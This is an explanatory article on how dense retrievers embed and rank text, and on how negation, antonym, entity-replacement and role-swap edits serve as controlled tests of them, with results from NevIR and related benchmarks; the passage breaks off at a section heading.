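# Negation and entity replacement as tests of dense retrieval

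## What does a dense retriever compare when it searches?

Dense retrieval searches text by meaning instead of by matching words. A neural network turns each document in a collection into a list of numbers, called an embedding or vector, and does the same with the query. The program then ranks the documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. A model that embeds the query and each document separately, as one vector each, is called a dense retriever or bi-encoder. Engineers use dense retrieval in web search, question answering and recommendation, and to find reference material for chatbots.

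Sentences with similar vectors can differ in meaning. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) take a 44-word sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars, which begins by saying that "additional funding may be available in Fiscal Year 2001". Changing "may be" to "may very well be" hardly alters the meaning, and the two versions have a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that their directions are unrelated. Changing "may be" to "may not be" negates the statement, yet its similarity to the original is higher, at 0.98.

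This pair is only an illustration, and it has limitations. The rewording adds two words, while the negation adds only one. The original and negated sentences also don't strictly contradict each other, since money that "may be available" also may not be, though an applicant would take them very differently. The embeddings come from SONAR, a model that Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) trained mainly to translate among 200 languages, not to search. But search models compute their scores in much the same way, and nothing in that calculation rules out this result.

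### From text to vector

The network first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. These vectors pass through the layers of a transformer, the design behind today's language models. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. By the last layer, the vector for "available" depends on its neighbours, including a nearby "not". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in their survey of the field, *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, that every token in encoder models such as BERT draws on all the others, while a token in decoder models, which generate text, draws only on what comes before it.

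The sentence is now a few dozen vectors, and the retriever needs one. Pooling gets it there with a weighted sum:

$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the final vector of token $i$, and the weights $\alpha_i$ depend on the model. Mean pooling sets every weight to $1/n$. Many BERT-type models put all the weight on a special first token. Decoder models usually put it on the last token, because only that token has drawn on the whole text. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of decoder models that append an end-of-text marker to the input and use the marker's final vector as the embedding. The embedding has between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, depending on the size of the model, and is the same length for a six-word question as for a long report.

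A final step usually divides each text's vector by its length, so that all the vectors have length 1 and differ only in direction.

Averaging can lose information because two quite different sets of token vectors can have the same mean. In *Why Mean Pooling Works*, Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) measured this problem with a score that runs from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the averages coincide while the spread of the token vectors differs as much as it can). Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, plain BERT averaged 0.396, while GTE-base, an embedding model built on BERT, averaged 0.018. Seven of the eight embedding models they tested scored lower than the models they were built on. These results suggest that averaging does little harm in embedding models in general. But the texts were paired at random, such as a note on Virginia Woolf with one on a Canadian politician's birthplace, so we can infer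 little about two texts that differ by a single "not".

### Ranking by cosine

For a query vector $q$ and a document vector $d$, cosine similarity is

$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

and when both vectors have length 1 the denominator drops out. What remains is to multiply the vectors number by number and add up. Take a toy query at (0.6, 0.8), one document at (0.8, 0.6) and another at (1, 0). The sums are 0.96 and 0.6, so the document at (0.8, 0.6) ranks first. In terms of angles, 0.96 is about 16 degrees and the 0.98 of the Fulbright example about 11.

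A detail can be recoverable from a vector and still barely affect the cosine used for ranking, so a high cosine does not mean that the vector has lost the detail. SONAR includes a decoder that turns vectors back into text, and Duquenne and colleagues show it reconstructing a long sentence about a professor of medicine in Halifax. The output keeps the name, the university and the city, with only small changes such as "warned" for "cautioned". The researchers point out that the decoder may have filled in some of the text because it is good at producing fluent sentences.

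Dense retrieval is practical for large collections because a document's vector does not depend on the query. An operator can embed the whole collection once and store the result. Each new query then requires one pass through the network and a search for nearby vectors, which standard indexes do quickly without comparing every pair. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) combines 18 public datasets into a benchmark for comparing retrieval methods. Several of them hold millions of documents, and the largest holds nearly 15 million. Qwen3 keeps the advantage of stored vectors by applying instructions only to queries. A user can put an instruction before the query to say what sort of match is wanted, and the same document vectors serve every task.

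The price is that the network must settle on a document's vector before anyone knows what the query will be.

### Contrastive training

A transformer fresh from language modelling gives mediocre embeddings. What turns it into a retriever is contrastive training, which adjusts the network so that a query's vector moves towards a passage known to answer it and away from other passages. The usual loss function, InfoNCE, appears in nearly the same form in Zhang and colleagues' survey and in Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*:

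$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s(q,p_i^-)/\tau}}$$

Here $p^+$ is the relevant passage, the $p_i^-$ are the $N$ others (the "negatives"), and $s$ is the similarity, normally the cosine. The fraction is the relevant passage's share of the total, and the loss approaches 0 as that share approaches 1. The temperature $\tau$ is a small number that magnifies differences in similarity.

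If $\tau$ is 0.1 and the relevant passage scores 0.8, then against a single negative that scores 0.7, the relevant passage's share is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the negative scores 0.1 instead, the share is 99.9% and the loss is about 0.001. A negative that is already far away therefore has almost no effect on training, which is why engineers often add hard negatives, texts that resemble the right answer but are wrong.

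Most negatives are not of that kind. The easiest source is the training batch, where the passages that answer the other queries serve as negatives for each query. Batches can be huge. The survey by Zhang and colleagues cites one model, E5, with 32,768 pairs per batch. Nearly all of those passages concern some other subject, so a network can get the loss very low by learning to tell subjects apart. It will seldom see a negative that is the relevant passage with a "not" added, and where such a pair never occurs, the loss does not directly train the network to separate the two passages.

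### Four ways to score a pair

Dense retrieval is one of four common designs. They differ in what information about the two texts can reach the score.

| Design | Kept for each document | What the score depends on | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | word counts | shared words, their rarity, document length | whole collection |
| Dense retriever | one vector | the angle between two vectors | whole collection |
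| Late interaction | one vector per token | each query token's best match in the document | whole collection with a special index, or a shortlist |
| Cross-encoder | nothing | all tokens of both texts, jointly | a shortlist |

BM25 is the old standard and uses no neural network. Xu, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval*, give the formula:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q \cap d} \mathrm{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{\mathrm{avgdl}}\right)}$$

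Here $f_t$ counts how often the word $t$ occurs in the document, and IDF is larger for rarer words. The document's own length is $|d|$, while avgdl is the mean length across everything being searched. The operator chooses the constants $k_1$ and $b$. The sum includes only words that the query and document share. If the query doesn't contain "not", a "not" in the document changes the score only by making the document one word longer. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get identical scores for every query.

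A dense retriever can in principle distinguish texts that differ only in word order or negation, because attention lets both affect the token vectors before pooling. Whether these differences change the angle between the query and passage vectors depends on how the model was trained.

Late interaction skips the pooling. It keeps all the token vectors and compares them at search time with an operation known as MaxSim. *NeoMME* (2026), which compares the neural designs in the course of building a multilingual encoder, writes it as

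$$s(q,d) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\, \langle q_i, d_j \rangle$$

with $m$ query tokens. For each of them the program finds the most similar document token, and then it averages. More detail gets through than with a single vector. But a document token that is nobody's best match drops out of the sum, and an inserted "not" can easily be such a token. It then affects the score only through what it did earlier to its neighbours' vectors.

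A cross-encoder takes the query and document as one input, so attention runs between the two texts as well as within each. In the Qwen3 version, the network receives the instruction, the query and the document, and the score reflects how likely it is to produce "yes" rather than "no" as its next word. But there is no document vector to store, so every pair needs its own pass through the network, and the computation grows with the square of the text's length. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) observes that this makes the design impractical for searching a large collection from scratch.

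Working systems therefore tend to combine them. BM25 or a dense retriever picks a few hundred or a thousand candidates, and a cross-encoder reranks them. The cross-encoder never scores passages that the first stage misses. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the top passages then go into the prompt of a language model, which can draw on them in its answer. This gives the model access to recent or private documents without retraining.

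### The same subject or the same claim

*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (Ralev, Baral and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things people may want from a similarity score, topical matching and identity-level matching. A doctor who wonders whether a drug prevents strokes needs topical matching, because trials that found no effect matter as much as those that found one. An editor checking whether a database already contains a certain statement needs identity-level matching, where a candidate counts only if it "expresses the same proposition up to paraphrase", so a passage denying the statement would be an error.

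Standard retrieval data mostly reward topical matching, and fact-checking data do so explicitly, because a passage counts as relevant whether it supports or refutes the claim. For *FEVER* (2018), a large collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, annotators marked sentences that support or refute each claim. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) gives the training counts as 80,035 supported claims and 29,775 refuted ones, so about 27% of the claims with evidence are refuted. BEIR includes FEVER as a retrieval task, and embedding models also train on it. *Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages* (2025) and *Enhancing Lexicon-Based Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2025) both give its instruction as "Given a claim, retrieve documents that support or refute the claim". For a refuted claim, contrastive training therefore pulls the claim's vector towards a passage that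 contradicts it. The instruction for ArguAna, another BEIR dataset, is to find documents that refute the claim, so the right answer always disagrees with the query.

This is what the doctor needs. But the training data for modern embedding models also includes paraphrases, duplicate questions, and pairs of sentences that annotators have marked as agreeing or contradicting. One vector per document has to serve all these purposes at once, with at most an instruction added to the query to specify which applies.

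The instruction does little to help a retriever tell one side of an argument from the other. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) asked embedding models for arguments that support or attack a claim. For each query, they checked as many top results as there were correct arguments. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of those results addressed the right claim from the wrong side. That is not far from the result of ignoring stance, since a model that matched topics perfectly but ignored stance would be wrong about half the time if the two sides were equally numerous. Deleting the word that named the stance, such as "supporting", changed the query's cosine similarity with the wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average.

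Sparacino and colleagues then passed the results to Qwen3's cross-encoder, which is trained to judge relevance and takes both texts in full as input, and the error fell only to 38.5%. This was one reranker on one dataset, but it suggests that compressing a text into one vector is not the only cause of the error, because the cross-encoder had the full texts and still accepted arguments for the wrong side.

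## How are negation and entity replacement used as controlled tests?

The arguments that Sparacino and colleagues searched differed in wording, length and content as well as in stance, so it is hard to tell what caused the models' errors. In a controlled test, the researcher takes one sentence, the anchor, makes a small known change to it and looks at how the similarity changes. When two texts differ only by a single "not", little else can explain the result.

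Take as the anchor "Norway will accept Denmark's offer". It names two countries, and its verb has a direction, since one side makes the offer and the other accepts it. The common edits look like this:

| Edit | Example | Same claim? | Expected similarity to the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Norway will agree to Denmark's proposal. | yes | highest |
| Double negation | It is not true that Norway will not accept Denmark's offer. | yes | near the paraphrase, above the shallow negation |
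| Shallow negation | Norway will not accept Denmark's offer. | no, the opposite | below the paraphrase and the double negation |
| Antonym | Norway will reject Denmark's offer. | no, incompatible | below the paraphrase, about level with the shallow negation |
| Partial entity replacement | Norway will accept Finland's offer. | no, another offer | below the paraphrase, above the full replacement |
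| Full entity replacement | Sweden will accept Finland's offer. | no, another event | below the partial replacement |
| Role swap | Denmark will accept Norway's offer. | no, the reverse deal | below the paraphrase |

The last column assumes identity-level matching, which is stricter than topical matching. Ralev and colleagues single out negation and role swaps as edits that flip the meaning but leave the similarity high. Under topical matching, that high similarity would not be an error, because the negated and swapped sentences are still about Norway, Denmark and an offer.

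The strict standard still doesn't settle some rankings. The anchor and its negation concern the same event but cannot both be true. "Sweden will accept Finland's offer" concerns a different event and is compatible with the anchor. It isn't obvious whether this sentence or the negation is closer in meaning to the anchor, so a test that required a particular ranking would mostly reflect its designer's preference.

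A single similarity score also has no correct value. In *Exploring Semantic Properties of Sentence Embeddings*, Zhu, Li and de Melo (2018) compare "A rabbit is jumping over the fence" with the same sentence containing "not jumping". They expect a fairly high cosine because both sentences touch on the same themes, so a high score alone proves little. They therefore add "A rabbit is hopping over the fence" and test whether the model places it closer to the original than the negated sentence is. Researchers still use such triplets, which consist of an anchor, a text that should be close to it (the positive) and a text that should be farther away (the negative).

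### Reacting to "not" or composing it

A model could pass the rabbit test without handling negation properly. Suppose that training has taught it to push any text containing "not" away from texts without one. It would rank every paraphrase above every shallow negation and get full marks. Double negation exposes the trick. A model that merely reacts to negative words will push a sentence with two of them at least as far away as a sentence with one, whereas a model that composes the negations will bring it back:

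$$\cos(\text{anchor}, \text{double negation}) > \cos(\text{anchor}, \text{shallow negation})$$

A failure here is harder to interpret than a success, because the double negation in the table adds six words to the anchor and the shallow negation adds only one. A model that ignored negation and relied on word overlap would also get the order wrong. One remedy is a control sentence that adds six words without changing the meaning, such as "It is quite true that Norway will surely accept Denmark's offer". If the control stays close to the anchor while the double negation moves away, the cause is the negative words rather than the extra length.

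*The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) shows how much such controls can change a test's conclusion. It tests language models that fill in a missing word after a short affirmative or negative context sentence. The controls include a double negation and a version that replaces "not" with an adverb that doesn't negate the sentence. Of four models examined in detail, only roberta-large reasonably met the criteria. Bert-large passed the basic test but failed the controls, so it probably relied on something shallower than an understanding of negation. These models predict words rather than rank documents, but many retrievers began as models of this kind.

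Another control keeps the "not" but moves it to a part of the sentence that doesn't affect the claim being tested, as in "Norway, which did not consult Sweden, will accept Denmark's offer". Here the negation applies to the consulting, not the acceptance. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) describes a benchmark that includes examples with no negation, examples where the negation applies to the word that matters, and examples where it applies to something else. A model that reacts only to the presence of "not" will treat the last two groups alike.

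A test can also keep the negation but change its wording. Zhu and colleagues compared sentences such as "There is no girl cutting butter into two pieces" with a version that uses "isn't cutting", and expected the two negated sentences to be closer to each other than either is to the affirmative original. Averaging ordinary word vectors produced this result in under 2% of 516 triplets. InferSent, a sentence encoder trained partly on pairs marked as contradictory, produced it in 86%.

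### Double negatives that do not quite cancel

The two negatives in "It is not true that Norway will not accept" cancel exactly, but few people write that way. The more natural "Norway will not reject Denmark's offer" is weaker than the anchor, because Norway might let the deadline pass without answering. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) gives "I don't dislike cars" as an understatement of "I like cars". Similarly, "not unhappy" can describe someone who is neither happy nor unhappy. Two negatives can also strengthen each other, as in "I didn't see nothing" in many English dialects. *NEGATE* (2026), which tests video generators with prompts such as "a stage that is not unlit", notes that whether a double negation cancels or intensifies depends on context.

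*"Not not bad" is not "bad"* (2013) suggests how a vector could represent such cases. It divides a word's meaning into a domain, roughly the subject it belongs to, and a value within that domain. "Not" keeps the domain but inverts part of the value and scales it. With a scale of one half, a value of 1 becomes −0.5 after one negation and 0.25 after two. The second negation restores the sign but not the full strength, which fits "not bad" rather well. The scheme also explains why a negated sentence should stay fairly close to its original, since the domain is unchanged.

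A fair test should therefore require only that the double negation be closer to the anchor than the shallow negation is. Requiring it to be as close as a paraphrase would penalise a model for correctly distinguishing "not unhappy" from "happy".

The same reasoning applies to other weakened claims. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) uses a graded test in which each statement has a negated version, a version that begins "There is no evidence that", and a hedged version, with target similarity scores to the original of −1, 0 and 1 respectively. For the anchor, "Norway may accept Denmark's offer" should be closest, followed by "There is no evidence that Norway will accept Denmark's offer" and then the outright negation. The scores specify this order, and a model does not need to reproduce them as cosines. The test detects models that treat all doubtful or negative wordings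 alike.

Antonyms test whether a model can recognize a contradiction that contains no negative word, as in "Norway will reject Denmark's offer." A model that handles "not" correctly but places this sentence next to the anchor has learned about a few function words but little about which claims are incompatible.

### How much of the text has to change

Partial entity replacement changes one of the anchor's five words ("Norway will accept Finland's offer"), and full replacement changes two ("Sweden will accept Finland's offer"). A sound model should place the partial version closer to the anchor, since it still concerns Norway accepting something, but a model that just counts changed words will do the same. The comparison becomes useful when it includes a paraphrase that keeps the claim but changes at least as many words, such as "Norway will agree to Denmark's proposal." If the partial replacement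 scores above this paraphrase and the full replacement scores below it, the model lowers the score for a wrong name only when enough of the text has changed. Either replacement would equally mislead someone looking up which country made the offer.

The choice of substitute also affects how hard the test is. "Chile will accept Peru's offer" is a much easier test than the Swedish and Finnish version, because the new countries are on another continent and even a model that tracks only broad subjects should register the change. Replacing a country with a brand would be easier still, so researchers usually replace a name with another of the same type. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026), a study of how language models judge the similarity of two documents, automated this with spaCy, a standard language-processing toolkit. The program finds a named entity in a sentence and replaces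 it with another entity that has the same label elsewhere in the document. The edit is impossible if the sentence has no eligible name or the document contains no substitute, so test sets built this way tend to over-represent sentences from documents with many names.

A role swap keeps the same words and changes only who does what. Zhu and colleagues use the triplet "Lilly loves Imogen", "Imogen is loved by Lilly" and "Imogen loves Lilly", where the passive sentence keeps the meaning and the swapped one keeps the form. Averaged word vectors passed on none of 445 triplets of this type. This was almost inevitable, because an average of fixed word vectors doesn't depend on word order, so the swapped sentence's vector is almost identical to the original's and the passive sentence's can't be closer. The test needs a verb for which swapping the roles changes the meaning. "Norway met Denmark" and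 "Denmark met Norway" report the same meeting, so a model would be right to give them identical vectors.

Rules that generate thousands of edited sentences will produce some bad ones. Zhu and colleagues had people check their sentences, partly because a dictionary synonym for a verb often doesn't fit its context. Even when a triplet is grammatical, its expected order can be debatable. One of theirs contains "Octel said the purchase was expected", "The purchase was expected", and the negation of the first sentence. The first two sentences are required to be closer to each other than the first is to its negation. But Octel could be wrong or lying, so the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, and a strict reader might reject the required order.

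The positive in a triplet can also be made harder. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (2024) uses positives that imply the original sentence without restating it. For the anchor, an example would be "Norway has asked Denmark where to sign". The embedding model instructor-large tended to place the original farther from these implied versions than from negated ones. Since an implied version shares few words with the original, this result combines the difficulty of recognising an indirect statement of the claim with that of rejecting a direct denial of it.

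### Testing precision and equivalence together

A triplet can thus fail because the model puts the altered claim too close or the paraphrase too far away. *SURE or Not?* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports weaknesses of both kinds. Its benchmark, SURE, appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026 and divides semantic understanding into precision, abstraction and equivalence. The benchmark draws on three retrieval datasets: MS MARCO, which uses questions typed into Bing; Natural Questions (NQ), which uses Google searches answered from Wikipedia; and FiQA, which covers finance.

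Kong and colleagues tested ten retrievers with 110 million to 8 billion parameters, including general-purpose and domain-specific models. The retrievers struggled to detect fine differences in meaning across texts of varying information density, and to recognise when differently worded texts meant the same thing. Larger models were not necessarily better, but diverse training data generally helped on the harder retrieval tasks.

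The result on size makes it risky to assume that a larger model will fix the problem. However, models of different sizes usually differ in training data too, so a comparison of ten models can't isolate the effect of size. The result on paraphrase affects how we should interpret any triplet test, because a model that places a paraphrase far from the anchor may rank it below a negation even though the "not" did change the embedding.

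### Kinds of negation

So far "negation" has mostly meant adding "not", but English has many other ways of denying things. Petcu and colleagues sort them into ten types, drawing on logic, philosophy and linguistics. Their examples all concern films:

| Type | Typical signal | Query | Conflicting document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentential | no, not, none | films that do not feature Tom Hanks | *Forrest Gump* features Tom Hanks |
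| Exceptor | besides, except | Tom Hanks films besides *Forrest Gump* | *Forrest Gump* is widely acclaimed |
| Contradiction | all / some not | all films with Tom Hanks | some films without him |
| Contrary | all / none | all films with Tom Hanks | no films with him exist |
| Subcontradiction | some / some not | some films with Tom Hanks | some films without him |
| Affixal | un-, dis-, -less | films with unhappy endings | films with happy endings |
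| Implicit | fail, refuse, deny | Tom Hanks films that failed people's expectations | a film that succeeded with the public |
| Immediate antonyms | no degrees between | a professional film | a casual film |
| Mid antonyms | one end of a scale against a point along it | Tom Hanks runs very fast | he runs at a moderate pace |
| Polar antonyms | opposite ends of a scale | Tom Hanks runs very fast | he runs very slowly |

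Petcu and colleagues also distinguish negation that is visible within a single sentence from negation that appears only when two texts are compared. The first group contains sentential, affixal and implicit negation and exceptors. The second contains antonyms and quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some"), since "fast" is no more negative than "slow". A model that only reacts to negative words gets no help from pairs in the second group, so these pairs provide the same check across a whole benchmark that the antonym edit provides for one sentence.

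Not every row reverses a claim. The film examples for the three quantifier types are rather loose, because a list of films without Tom Hanks doesn't contradict a list of films with him. Statements about ministers show the three types more clearly. "All the ministers back the offer" and "some ministers do not back it" contradict each other, so exactly one must be true. "All back it" and "none back it" cannot both be true, but both are false if the cabinet is split. "Some back it" and "some do not" are both true of a split cabinet, so it would be odd to penalise a retriever for returning one in answer to the other.

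Exceptors cause a different problem. Petcu and colleagues describe them as subtraction from a set, such as all Tom Hanks films except *Forrest Gump*. Any document that satisfies this narrower request also satisfies the broader request for Tom Hanks films. If a test pairs these two queries, each with its own document, the narrower query has a sound right answer, but both documents may be acceptable for the broader one. The people who checked the data disagreed most about exceptors.

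To get examples of every type, Petcu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini propose 100 topics and find a Wikipedia page for each. The model extracted or adapted a passage with the required negation, wrote a query for it, and then removed the negation from the query. For one dataset, it wrote a new passage to answer the positive query. For the other, it removed the negation from the original passage, which keeps more of the wording. The datasets contain 1,505 and 1,479 instances, each with two queries and two documents.

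Two annotators checked 5% of the instances and picked the intended document for both queries in only about 66% of cases. They could also answer "both" or "neither", which makes a miss more likely than in a forced choice. A retriever that scores 70% on this data is not clearly worse than a careful person. The paper also defines polar antonyms as having degrees between them, but the instructions given to GPT-4o-mini define them as having none, so some of the antonym-type labels may be swapped.

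The taxonomy is perhaps most useful for checking what existing benchmarks contain. Petcu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to translate queries into logical formulas, then classified the queries by formula, with 87% balanced accuracy on their own data. In 225 validation pairs from NevIR, the best-known test of negation in retrieval, they found 79 sentential, 54 affixal and 44 implicit negations, 17 of other types, and 31 pairs in which the method identified no negation. In ExcluIR, a benchmark of queries that specify what to leave out, 2,820 of 3,452 pairs were exclusions. Good results on ExcluIR are therefore weak evidence that a model can handle a plain "not".

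### From similarity gap to triplet accuracy

The simplest measure subtracts one similarity from another. For an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ and a negative $n$, the similarity gap is $\cos(a,p) - \cos(a,n)$, and it should be above zero. Triplet accuracy is the share of triplets where it is. Over $N$ triplets,

$$\text{mean gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\cos(a_i,p_i)-\cos(a_i,n_i)\big]$$

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\cos(a_i,p_i)>\cos(a_i,n_i)\big]$$

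where the bold 1 counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. *LAMB* (2026), which presents a language model for Latin, uses both and counts a tie as a failure. That choice matters for minimal edits, because a model that gave the negated and paraphrased sentences identical vectors would otherwise get credit for them. Guessing gives 50%.

The average cosine gap and ranking accuracy can disagree about which model is better. On the 674 negation triplets of Zhu and colleagues, the sentence encoder SkipThought gave the synonym version an average cosine of 0.883 with the original and the negated version 0.820, a gap of 0.064. InferSent's averages were 0.947 and 0.886, a gap of 0.061. Yet InferSent ranked the synonym version above the negated one in 91% of the triplets, and SkipThought did so in only 78%. SkipThought's average must include some wide gaps that offset its more frequent failures.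 Averaged word vectors had a gap of only −0.014, but their accuracy was 13%. Their cosines were all close to 1, so even a small gap could be consistent across triplets. This makes gaps hard to compare between models, and accuracy is a safer measure of how often a model gets the order right.

### Pairwise accuracy and its 25% baseline

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) adds the queries that the triplets above leave out, since a search engine compares a query with documents. Each item pairs two paragraphs that differ in a negation with two queries, each answered by only one of the paragraphs. In the paper's example, both paragraphs say that steel alloys replaced nickel in coins in the later twentieth century. The first adds "except in the United States and Canada", while the second says that the change took place throughout those countries and elsewhere in the Americas. One query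 asks which countries did not replace nickel, and the other asks which did.

The model ranks the two documents for each query separately. There are four possible outcomes:

| First for query 1 | First for query 2 | Queries right | Pair counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| document 1 | document 2 | 2 | correct |
| document 1 | document 1 | 1 | wrong |
| document 2 | document 2 | 1 | wrong |
| document 2 | document 1 | 0 | wrong |

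Pairwise accuracy is the share of items for which a model ranks the documents correctly for both queries. A model that ranks at random has an independent 50% chance of being right on each query, so it gets both right 25% of the time.

A model that always ranks document 1 first is right on query 1 and wrong on query 2. Its accuracy is 50% when counted by query, the same as guessing, but 0% when counted by pair. Weller and colleagues chose the stricter count because retrievers in their early trials tended to rank the same document first for both queries, and they didn't want to give partial credit for that.

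More generally, let $r$ be the share of items where the same document wins both queries. If the model has no idea which query calls for which document, the remaining items should split evenly between correct and fully reversed, and

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1-r}{2}$$

Random ranking has $r = 0.5$, which gives a score of 25%. The score falls to 10% at $r = 0.8$ and to zero at $r = 1$. A score far below 25% usually means that adding or removing negation in the query seldom changes which document ranks higher. The model need not interpret negation backwards to score this low.

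The reason is easy to see for a dense retriever. With vectors of length 1, the model gets an item right only if

$$q_1 \cdot (d_1 - d_2) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad q_2 \cdot (d_1 - d_2) < 0$$

The result depends only on the sign of each query's dot product with the difference between the document vectors (document 1 minus document 2). The model can pass even if the documents have a cosine of 0.99, as long as the product is positive for query 1 and negative for query 2. But two queries that differ by a "not" often have similar vectors, so both products tend to have the same sign. For example, if the documents score 0.82 and 0.80 for query 1, and 0.81 and 0.80 for query 2, document 1 ranks first for both and the model fails.

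Word matching is a good check on this reading because Weller and colleagues did not let query writers use a word that occurred in only one of the two paragraphs. A method that matches words therefore has almost no way to tell the paragraphs apart. TF-IDF, a simple relative of BM25, scored 2%. It scored above zero only because the rule didn't exclude some partial matches, such as a singular for a plural.

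Weller and colleagues did, however, find some reversals, which were uncommon overall but most frequent among dense retrievers. RocketQA reversed about 20% of pairs, and its two dense versions got only 8% to 9% right. The even split in the formula doesn't hold for such a model, and indifference to polarity doesn't fully explain its results.

When a study reports accuracy by query and by pair, we can calculate how often a model gets both queries, only one, or neither right. Accuracy by query equals the share of items with both queries right, which is the accuracy by pair, plus half the share with exactly one right. *NSFL* (2026), which proposes a way of rescoring results for queries with logical operators, reports 61.1% by query and 25.6% by pair for the embedding model BGE-Large on NevIR. Twice the difference is 71%, the share of items where the model ranked the same document first for both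 queries. It got both queries wrong on the remaining 3% or so. Random ranking would get both right on 25% of items, rank the same document first on 50%, and get both wrong on 25%. BGE-Large's accuracy by pair is almost exactly what random ranking would produce, but when its top document changed with the query, it changed in the right direction nearly nine times in ten.

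## How often do retrievers ignore a negation?

BGE-Large scores only 25.6% on NevIR, but none of the nine dense retrievers that Weller and colleagues tested in 2023 scored above 11.1%. Scores have since risen, much more for rerankers than for dense retrievers. Results also depend on whether the negation is in the document or the query. NevIR mainly tests whether a model accounts for negation in documents, while other benchmarks test whether it handles exclusions such as "besides" or "except" in queries. The same model can do badly on one kind of test and fairly well on the other.

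### Building NevIR

Weller and colleagues started from CondaQA, a reading-comprehension dataset about negation. Its creators had taken natural paragraphs containing a negation and asked people to edit them in three ways: paraphrasing the negated statement, changing what the negation applied to, and undoing the negation. Weller and colleagues left out the paraphrases, which don't change the meaning, and ended up with 2,556 pairs of paragraphs, 1,383 of them for testing. The paragraphs average about 115 words, and the two in a pair usually differ by five to ten words.

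Crowd workers then wrote the two queries for each pair. Each answer had to be a phrase from the text, because a yes-or-no question would have an answer in both paragraphs. Each query had to identify its subject well enough for someone to find the paragraph in a large collection, which ruled out questions like "when was he born?". The queries could not use words found in only one of the paragraphs, and both were supposed to have the same answer.

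In the nickel example, the first query is "What countries did not replace nickel with iron alloys in the 20th century?", and the second asks which countries did. Under these rules, the writer could not use "except" in the first query, or "throughout", "elsewhere" or "Americas" in the second. Both paragraphs name the United States and Canada, which are the answer to the first query and most of the answer to the second, so looking for country names doesn't help a model choose between them. It has to connect "did not replace" with "except", and "replaced" with "throughout".

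BM25 can't rank the right paragraph first for both queries. The two paragraphs contain "countries", "nickel", "iron", "alloys" and "century" equally often, and neither contains "not". If the program ignores very common words such as "the", it can distinguish the paragraphs only by length. BM25 scores shorter documents slightly higher, so it ranks the first paragraph, which is slightly shorter, higher for both queries. It gets one query right and receives no credit for the pair.

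The example is imperfect, because a paragraph saying that steel alloys replaced nickel everywhere "except in the United States and Canada" contains some information about which countries replaced it, even if it names none of them. The second paragraph is still the better answer to the second query, but this is only a difference of degree.

### Scores by design

| Design | Models tested in 2023 | Pairwise accuracy |
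|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (word matching) | 1 | 2% |
| Dense retrievers | 9 | 7–11% |
| Late interaction (ColBERT) | 2 | 13–20% |
| Cross-encoders | 9 | 22–51% |
| Random ranking | – | 25% |
| People | 3 people, 10 items | 100% |

Every dense retriever scored far below chance. Pre-training methods and training data made little difference. ColBERT did better, although Weller and colleagues found that it ignored the negation words. In every example they inspected from the first version of ColBERT, no query token had a negation word as its best match in the document. In one example, the query's "not" matched "usually", and "rather", the word that carried the contrast, was not the best match for any query token.

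Larger cross-encoders did better than smaller ones. The smallest MonoT5 model, with 61 million parameters, got 27.7% of pairs right, and the largest, with 2.85 billion, got 50.6%, the best score in the 2023 study.

Cross-encoders trained on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), where negation is common, generally did better than those trained on MS MARCO, where it is rare. But when the inference-trained models made mistakes, they strongly tended to rank the paragraph with the negation first for both queries. They had apparently learned to notice negative words, but not always to match them to the right query.

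When Petcu and colleagues split NevIR by type of negation, every model did better on sentential negation (a plain "not") than on affixal negation ("unhappy") or implicit negation ("refuse"). How the editors had changed the paragraph seemed to matter less. For the largest MonoT5, Weller and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between paragraphs where the editor had undone the negation and those where the editor had changed its scope.

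The human score of 100% is less certain than the model scores. Three people ranked ten randomly chosen items and made no mistakes, but someone who ranks only 75% of pairs correctly would still get all ten right about 6% of the time. *Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a human review of 76 NevIR queries in which 19 were ties and 4 were impossible to settle. Of the 52 clear preferences that could be compared with the official labels, 47 agreed with them. This was a small review of development data, but it suggests that a careful reader would score somewhat below 100% on the full test.

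### Two years of newer models

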